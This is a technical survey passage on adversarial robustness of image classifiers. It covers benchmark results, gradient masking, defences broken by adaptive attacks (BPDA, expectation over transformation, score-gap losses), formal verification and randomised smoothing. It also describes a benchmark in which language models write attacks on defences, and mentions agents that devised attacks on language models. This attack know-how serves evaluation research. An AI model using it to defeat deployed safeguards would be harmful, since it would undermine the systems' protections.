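| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Under the ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack still makes the leading defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks misclassify about one in five of the images they otherwise label correctly. These networks also make more mistakes on clean images than the best undefended networks. Part of that gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best undefended networks often have different designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet network with an undefended one of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 8.5 points, about half the gap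 to the best undefended network.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. These attacks measure the size of that change for each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

They started with seven such attacks, each of which can target different wrong labels or, in most cases, restart from different points. For each image, they recorded the shortest distance that any attack found. Running every attack in full would take a lot of computation, so they built smaller sets of attacks with a greedy procedure. At each stage, the procedure gives more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per added pass, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They built the sets on 17 defended networks and tested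 them on 13 others.

Measured robustness changed little on average. With 12,000 passes, average robust accuracy at the standard budgets was 1.5 points lower than with AutoAttack for ℓ2, 0.6 points lower for ℓ1, and 0.2 points higher for ℓ∞. (The ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.) RobustBench's best-known scores therefore held up against a different and fairly compute-intensive set of attacks. The largest change was for an ImageNet network under an ℓ2 budget of 3, whose robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so nearly a quarter of its apparent robustness had been due to AutoAttack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

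Scionis and colleagues also compare attacks over the whole range of budgets, and their sets do better on this measure. But the measure compares results with the best from their own seven attacks, which favours sets drawn from those seven. The comparison at fixed budgets is therefore fairer to AutoAttack.

They also found that rankings depend on the budget. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places. Some reordering is inevitable, because at a budget of zero the ranking reflects accuracy on clean images. Among the ImageNet networks, they found only one pair that changed places at an ℓ∞ budget above the standard one.

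To save effort when comparing two defences, they suggest rejecting a new defence if it already scores below an established one after 4,000 passes, since more passes can only lower its score. This is a sensible rule for choosing between products, but it does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because both scores are upper bounds and a better attack might reduce the established defence's score much further. All seven attacks rely on gradients, so the sets cannot properly test a defence that masks gradients.

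### Multimodal models

Multimodal models answer questions about pictures. In many of them, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that a language model processes along with the question. If the weights are public, an attacker can compute a gradient through the whole system and use it to alter the picture as before.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses projected gradient descent to search for attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attacks made both models less accurate at answering questions about photographs. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. A smaller loss is weak evidence of robustness when a model starts with lower accuracy. A model that falls from 60% to 30% loses more points than one that falls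 from 40% to 20%, but both lose half their correct answers.

Some defended vision-language models do fairly well on narrow tasks. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.93% robust accuracy at recognising pet breeds under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. To save computing time, the researchers ran only the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack, so the full set might give a lower score. Neither study tested the leading commercial models, whose weights are private.

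### Changes that the budget leaves out

Attackers are not limited to the norm a developer trained against. The table shows the robust accuracy that Scionis and colleagues measured for four CIFAR-10 networks with 12,000 passes.

| Attacks used in training | ℓ1 budget 12 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
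| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was the most robust of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks against those attacks, but changes concentrated in fewer pixels fooled it on most images. The network trained against all three norms had more even results, but not the best score in any column. The networks differ in design as well as training, so the table cannot show how much each kind of training contributed.

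*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) went beyond these norms. It tested 16 defended networks against nine types of change, including colour shifts, small distortions of shape and damage like that from JPEG compression. Each type was run at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Defences had improved on average, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

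That result depends partly on the strongest settings, since a large enough change defeats any classifier. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues also divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy they could achieve against it with adversarial training. A network with 30% accuracy where the best is 60% gets a score of 50. They also measure how sharply accuracy falls when an attack slightly exceeds the budget used in training, such as an ℓ2 change of 0.51 instead of 0.50. Ideally, such a small excess would make little difference.

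Talluri's more recent test of leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench found a similar problem on a smaller scale. The networks' worst-case robustness over several norms was 23.5 points below their average. A buyer who sees only the ℓ∞ score could easily overestimate how well such a network would withstand an attacker who can choose the kind of change.

### Robust networks and human categories

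Every test so far starts from a photograph and changes it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created new images instead in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. They looked for images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might classify an image as a lion and the other as a race car.

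The search used no gradients. An image generator turned 130 numbers into a picture, so the search took place in 130 dimensions instead of 150,528. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program tried 22 sets of numbers and shifted its next guesses towards those that produced the strongest disagreement. The researchers kept 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for each picture they saw.

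The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier, tested on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree, predicted the person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance.

The low figures are less bad than they seem, because the design fixed the average over the four classifiers at 50%. For every picture, one classifier in the pair favours the first label and the other favours the second, so exactly one of them agrees with any given answer. The design did not guarantee that people would agree with each other so strongly, or that all four classifiers would do about equally badly. The most robust of the four matched people's answers no better than the least robust.

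A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to create them. The classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately selected as difficult cases, so the gap does not measure how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. They also lie outside the budget around any test photograph, so a robust accuracy of 62%, or even 100%, would not limit errors on them.

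## Telling a robust defence from one that is only hard to attack

High robust accuracy can mean that a defended classifier has few adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size, or that it has many and the attacks missed them. An auditor therefore has to work out why the attacks failed.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if it does not lead to an adversarial example. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an image does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Robustness is a separate property that depends on how far away those examples are, so a network can be robust, have masked gradients, both or neither.

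The earlier attack on the three-pixel "cat" classifier changed (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which lowered the score from 0.08 to −0.02. If the developer now rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying, a tiny change to a pixel has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stays at the original picture. But rounding doesn't change (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which still scores −0.02, so the defence has stopped the attack without removing the adversarial example.

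An attacker can get around the rounding by keeping it when computing the score and ignoring it when computing the gradient. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces a troublesome step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random noise instead, each run gives a different gradient, so the attacker averages the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

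### Warning signs

Some test results cannot occur if an attack is finding the most damaging change:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, treats this as the main sign of masking when the black-box attack is one transferred from another model.
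- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. An ℓ∞ budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a photograph with any other image, including a clean photograph of a different class.
- Accuracy rises as the budget grows. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one.

These signs show that the attack failed, but a programming error or too few steps could also have caused the failure. An attack can also fail without producing any of these signs.

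A large gap between the success rates of two attacks is also suspicious. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that raises a small network's accuracy under projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 from about 5% to 56%. The researchers explain that it is hard for gradient searches to find effective directions on these networks, which is close to the definition of masking. They also note that AutoAttack can find such directions even when gradients are unreliable.

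### The record of broken defences

Gradient masking has misled researchers many times. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a group of newly published defences, most of them by getting around masked gradients. Talluri counts seven, while Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count eight in *AutoAdvExBench*. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020. In all, Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

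According to Zhang and colleagues, every defence tested only by attacks has eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. But Talluri reports that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can also appear more robust than it is, because it masks gradients at some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness.

Attackers choose defences that look weak or instructive, so these are not a random sample. The record is still a good reason to doubt a new defence until several people have tried hard to break it.

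### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to deserve more confidence. "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their outputs with a rule called CrossMax.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" scores of 5 and 2, 4 and 3, and 1 and 6. The average favours "dog", by 3.67 to 3.33, because the third layer scores it so highly. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which leaves 0 and −3, 0 and −1, and −5 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes a middling value for each class instead of the average, here the second-highest.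 This gives "cat" 0 and "dog" −1, so "cat" wins, as it does in two of the three layers.

This makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by fooling a single layer. But each final score also depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and which few can change abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide for the attacker's search.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. They also ran an attack that started from a blank image and aimed at "cat", with no limit on how much it could change the image, and it produced a picture with cat-like features. This evidence, which did not depend on an attack failing, suggested that attackers could follow the gradients and that the network used the same features as people do. Adversarially trained networks show the same effect.

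Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and first tested the original evaluation. When they plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random noise made it much smoother, so the noise had caused most of the spikes. They then ran a unit test by retraining the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

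Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average to find out what it contributed. The network became much easier to attack, which could mean either that CrossMax made the network robust or that it masked the gradients. They therefore tested the original defence on the images that had fooled the averaged version. Many of them fooled it too, so the original defence had adversarial examples all along. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with perturbations kept within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

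| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that cannot explain a fall of 50 points. They did not test the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported. That result came from larger models trained for longer, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release.

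Fort also found a mistake in the attack. The first version of the evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a change could be up to k times as large as the rules allowed. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which combines the work of two teams. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and use a separate program to test them on the original defence.

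The cat-like pictures were real, but they were not evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but networks that are not robust can have them too. ME-Net, an earlier defence, had also produced interpretable changes despite its low robustness.

### Ballots and rounding errors

Gradients can also vanish in an undefended network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained standard classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images on a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks.

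The gradient was zero because the computer's 32-bit arithmetic turned a very small confidence into 0. For one image, a ResNet-20 gave "marked" a score of 49.2 and "blank" a score of −48.6. To convert scores into confidences, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The confidence in "blank" should have been about 3×10⁻⁴³, but the computer stored it as 0 and the confidence in "marked" as 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss starts from the difference between the confidences and the correct answer, which was (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). The backward pass multiplies everything else by these zeros, so the whole gradient was zero. On a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the smaller confidence was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could store, so the gradient was not zero.

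To fix this, the attack can ignore the confidences and reduce the gap between the two scores, z_marked − z_blank. Mahmood and colleagues ran the same gradient attack with each loss. The table shows robust accuracy for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on clear marks and the other on both clear and ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
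|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Score gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear only | Score gap | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Two of the warning signs appear in the cross-entropy rows. Accuracy rises with the budget for one network and never reaches zero for either. The score-gap rows show that masking alone does not indicate whether a network is robust. The network trained on both kinds of marks had no robustness, while the one trained on clear marks withstood every change of up to 8/255 that the better attack found. But that second network would be of little use in an election, because it labelled only 79% of images correctly on a test set that included ambiguous marks.

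A robust accuracy that sounds high may also be too low for the purpose. Mahmood and colleagues describe a two-candidate race in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank and someone has tampered with the printing of every ballot, so that an empty bubble may be read as a vote. Tampering that works on only 10% of ballots can turn a two-point lead into a half-point defeat. They attacked common types of network, not the software in any real voting machine.

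### Purification by compression

A purification defence cleans up the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defences that compress and then reconstruct each photograph, which is meant to remove the adversarial change. Some compression models are designed only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are designed for realism, and fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the real detail.

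They built attacks against these defences. One used the compression model's own gradients, and another used the gradients of a second network trained to imitate it. For a third, they assumed that compression left the image unchanged. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack they found for each defence.

| Compression model | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism | 16/255, low realism | 16/255, high realism |
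|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% | 2.9% | 6.4% |

The attack succeeded almost completely against Hyperprior, and JPEG did little better, keeping 5.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The realistic versions were always harder to break, but none was very robust. The best kept 39% accuracy at a budget where the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps 62%.

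Räber and colleagues conclude that the advantage of realism is not due to masking. They may be right, but their attacks used ten steps by default, while Zhang and colleagues used hundreds. Räber and colleagues also tried only one kind of attack on MRIC, the defence with the best result at 4/255.

Diffusion purification, a similar defence, gives another reason for caution. It uses an image generator to turn the altered photograph back into a realistic one. Räber and colleagues note that one such method fell to an attack, and that the researchers who broke it tested their improved version only against that attack. Talluri reports that diffusion purification later failed more generally, once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the defence's randomness enough times.

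### Why the search for attacks has no natural end

Each of these defences required a different change to the attack. Replacing cross-entropy with the score gap would not have removed the random noise in the ensemble defence, and averaging over noise would not have helped with the ballots, where the gradient was zero every time. An attack designed before a defence existed cannot be tailored to how that defence works. AutoAttack, for example, fooled the ensemble defence on only 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while the adaptive attack fooled it on more than 85%.

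The techniques that broke the ensemble defence were all several years old. Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas and mainly requires applying known ones thoroughly. They hold developers responsible for trying every plausible attack before claiming robustness.

No one can list every possible attack. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble defence's measured accuracy under attack fell from 61.8% to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and then 11.3%. An evaluator who stopped at 27.5% would have used a careful adaptive attack and still reported more than twice the accuracy found after a few more adjustments. The 11.3% could fall too. According to Talluri, one newer attack yields lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

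An evaluator can collect evidence that an attack is close to the strongest possible. The attack should pass the unit test, reduce accuracy to zero under a large perturbation budget, and stop improving when given more computing time. Agreement between teams also helps. A second attack on the ensemble defence, based on a different search method, reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10. But both attacks relied on replacing CrossMax with an average, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

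### Attacks written by language models

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so many defences are never tested against a good one. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can carry out these attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 simplified versions from a course on breaking defences. The model receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

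The researchers divided the work into four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable so that it has usable gradients, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences (17% in one passage). A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke more of the real defences (11 of 51, or 22%) but fewer of the exercises (13 of 24, or 54%).

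Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run and made 22 differentiable. In one case, it replaced a step that had no gradient with a step that just added up the pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a one-step attack worked but masking stopped a longer one, the model never found the right fix. Many failures had nothing to do with how robust the defence was. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

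The published version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports higher scores from July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

No scores for 2026 models appear to be public, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents also become reliable at breaking image defences, developers could test every new defence with an adaptive attack before publishing it. Running the first version of the benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so price would not be an obstacle. However, an agent's failure to break a defence would still be weak evidence of robustness, especially if the agent got stuck on old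 code.

### Scores that need no attack

Some researchers want to test robustness without running attacks. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose structural gradient alignment, which checks whether a network's gradient follows the shapes in a photograph. They hypothesize that robust networks are sensitive along stable outlines, while fragile ones are sensitive in scattered places.

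The method takes about ten unlabelled photographs, which need not resemble the network's usual inputs. For each one, it computes the gradient of the loss for the label that the network itself chose, and reduces it to positive, negative and, at some settings, inactive entries. It then finds the strongest edges in the photograph and in this gradient picture, and measures how well they overlap. One of the overlap measures is

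2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A and B are the sets of edge pixels. If the photograph has 10 edge pixels, the gradient picture has 8 and they share 6, the overlap is 12/18, or 0.67. The average over the photographs is the network's score.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of 38 models with rankings based mainly on a 50-step gradient attack. The two methods ordered 83.7% of model pairs the same way on average, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was about 96% for classifiers tested under an ℓ2 budget, but only 70% to 76% for models that answer questions about pictures. Scoring 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, while AutoAttack needed over five hours for one of them.

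For ordinary networks, this is a quick way to decide which ones to attack first, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for that. But the score only ranks models within a group, so it cannot show that any of them is robust enough. The ranking also depends on settings such as how much to blur the pictures. The best settings would have given 97.8% agreement, but nobody could have identified them without already knowing the attack results.

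The comparison also treats the attack's ranking as correct, but masking can distort that ranking. If a group included a network like the ensemble defence, which still scored 54% after 500 steps of plain gradient descent, a measure could agree with the attack and still be wrong about that network. When the measure and the attack disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. For example, one model ranked first of seven under attack but usually fifth by alignment, and Wang and colleagues do not settle why.

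The score's proponents argue that it is hard to manipulate because the evaluator picks the photographs, so a developer could raise it only by changing the network's gradients, which might also make the network more robust. The ensemble defence is evidence that better gradients don't guarantee robustness, because its gradients matched what people see but its robust accuracy was only 11%. A developer who knew the scoring rule could also train a network directly for gradients that follow outlines. Geirhos and colleagues managed something similar with feature visualisations.

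The score can also be too low. The ballot classifier trained on clear marks had no gradient on any test image, so its overlap would be zero, even though no attack within 8/255 fooled it. Wang and colleagues' main experiments do not include a network designed to score well without being robust. The ensemble defence would be an easy one to start with, since its code is public and its weakness is known.

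## Proving robustness by verification and by randomised smoothing

Better attacks kept lowering the measured accuracy of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, and a still better one might lower it further. A certificate would remove this uncertainty. It is a proof that no change within the budget, even one that no attacker would think to try, alters a classifier's answer on a given image.

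A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and on which it has been proved robust. This gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two main ways to prove robustness are verification, which analyses the weights of an existing network, and randomised smoothing, which turns the network into a different classifier that is easier to reason about.

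### Passing bounds through a network

Most verifiers deal with networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum), so it is either on and passes the sum along, or off and outputs 0. Consider a classifier for two-pixel pictures with three such units:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

The score is c − a − b, and a positive score means "cat". The picture (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. To prove that no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 alters the answer, a verifier must show that the score stays positive whenever both pixels are between 0.3 and 0.7.

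1. The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Here c is at least 0.1, while a and b are each at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.7. This proves nothing, because a and b can't both be 0.4 in the same picture.
2. Linear bounds keep track of how units depend on the pixels. The sum inside a lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and over that range a never rises above the straight line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. Similarly, b never rises above 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.2. When the verifier adds the two lines, the pixels cancel, so a + b is at most 0.4 and the score is at least −0.3. This is better but still not enough.
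3. The verifier then branches on a unit that could be either on or off. If x₁ ≥ x₂, a is on and b is off, and the score is exactly 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, the score is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

With a budget of 0.3, no proof of robustness exists, because the image (0.2, 0.3) is within that budget and scores −0.1. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample like this one. An incomplete verifier stops after the second step and may fail to certify an image that is robust.

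### How hard the worst case is

The example needed only one split to settle by branching, but a network with n undecided units can require up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. The exact question is whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints makes a ReLU network produce an output that satisfies others. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To show that finding one can be hard, they translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which names three true-or-false conditions and requires at least one to hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

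1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't, and it needs only one ReLU. The network adds up these values for all the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if some input satisfies the whole formula, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The difficulty comes from the units' two states. If every unit just passed its sum along, the question would reduce to linear programming, which computers can do efficiently, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

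Some theorists also estimated how fast the running time must grow. Such estimates often rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) states as the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, meaning in time that grows more slowly than every exponential. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Running-time bounds that assume the hypothesis have therefore lost that support. The NP-completeness result does not depend on it and still stands, although whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms remains open.

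NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. They proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, including that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### What verifiers can handle

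Those aircraft networks are now an easy test. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about them with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on a graphics processor. It proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 coordinates. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes were, so the result shows that verifiers can run on a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 withstands attacks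 that make changes of the usual size.

A network's architecture can also make it hard to verify, even when the network is small. The competition also included two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN certified only 123 of 200 images at a budget of 1/255 within 100 seconds each. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The organisers had left out images that were easy to certify, so the share doesn't measure the transformers' robustness.

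Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images, but the competition scored ten of its answers on other tests as incorrect. The transformer test could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed the images on which they could find adversarial examples. A separate test contains counterexamples hidden from ordinary attacks. On that test, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and a program called NeuralSAT gave eight. An auditor who relies on a certificate therefore also relies on the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

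Rounding can also make a running classifier behave differently from the one that was verified. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, and the order of operations can differ between machines. An image very close to the decision boundary may therefore be classified correctly on one machine and incorrectly on another.

### Training networks to be certifiable

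Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that bounds on its outputs stay tight. The table shows six networks trained this way for the competition. The competition's organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Unresolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
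| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide network, but it may not be more robust. If every unresolved image were robust, the standard network's true robust accuracy would be 72.6% and the wide network's would be 74.6%. The wide network might have lower certified accuracy only because it is harder to verify.

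Making a network certifiable also greatly reduces its accuracy. At 8/255, the certifiable networks label about 57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The leading network on RobustBench labels 75% correctly under attack at the same perturbation size, but that figure is not proven, and a stronger attack could lower it.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, a base classifier f labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of scale σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a copy. If that label has probability p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

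R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is again the bell-curve function from the half-space relation.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image x. An attacker who adds a change δ shifts the whole cloud by δ, but when δ is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Suppose f gives the label "panda" to a share p of the first cloud. The attacker wants that share to fall below one half in the second. Cohen and colleagues show that the base classifier most favourable to the attacker has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its errors on the far side. Even for that classifier, the share of "panda" in the second cloud is

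Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The formula gives the same distance as the half-space relation, which assumes a flat boundary. A real network could have an error much closer than this, but the smoothed classifier can't, because an isolated error in f affects only a few votes.

### Why samples are enough

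Random tests alone cannot give a worst-case guarantee for an ordinary network. Smoothing avoids this limitation because the theorem covers every nearby image and requires measuring only p, the probability of one label on noisy copies of one image. Random samples can reliably estimate this probability.

Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess which label the classifier returns most often under noise. They then draw 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound, with 99.9% confidence, on p, the probability that the classifier returns that label for a noisy copy. If the bound is no more than one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

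Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. If p were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, the chance of this happening would be less than 0.1%, so the procedure uses 0.99993 as the lower limit for p. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. That covers turning any one black pixel white, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, but not turning two white, which has a norm of 2.4.

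Drawing more samples increases the certified radius only slowly. If the classifier gave a million noisy copies the same label, the radius would rise from 3.8σ to about 4.3σ. If it gave only 80% of the copies the same label, the radius would be about 0.84σ, or 0.42 at σ = 0.5, however many samples the auditor drew.

Unlike a verifier's certificate, this one has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius because of an unlucky sample. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a developer certifies the vote but deploys the base network without the noise, the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

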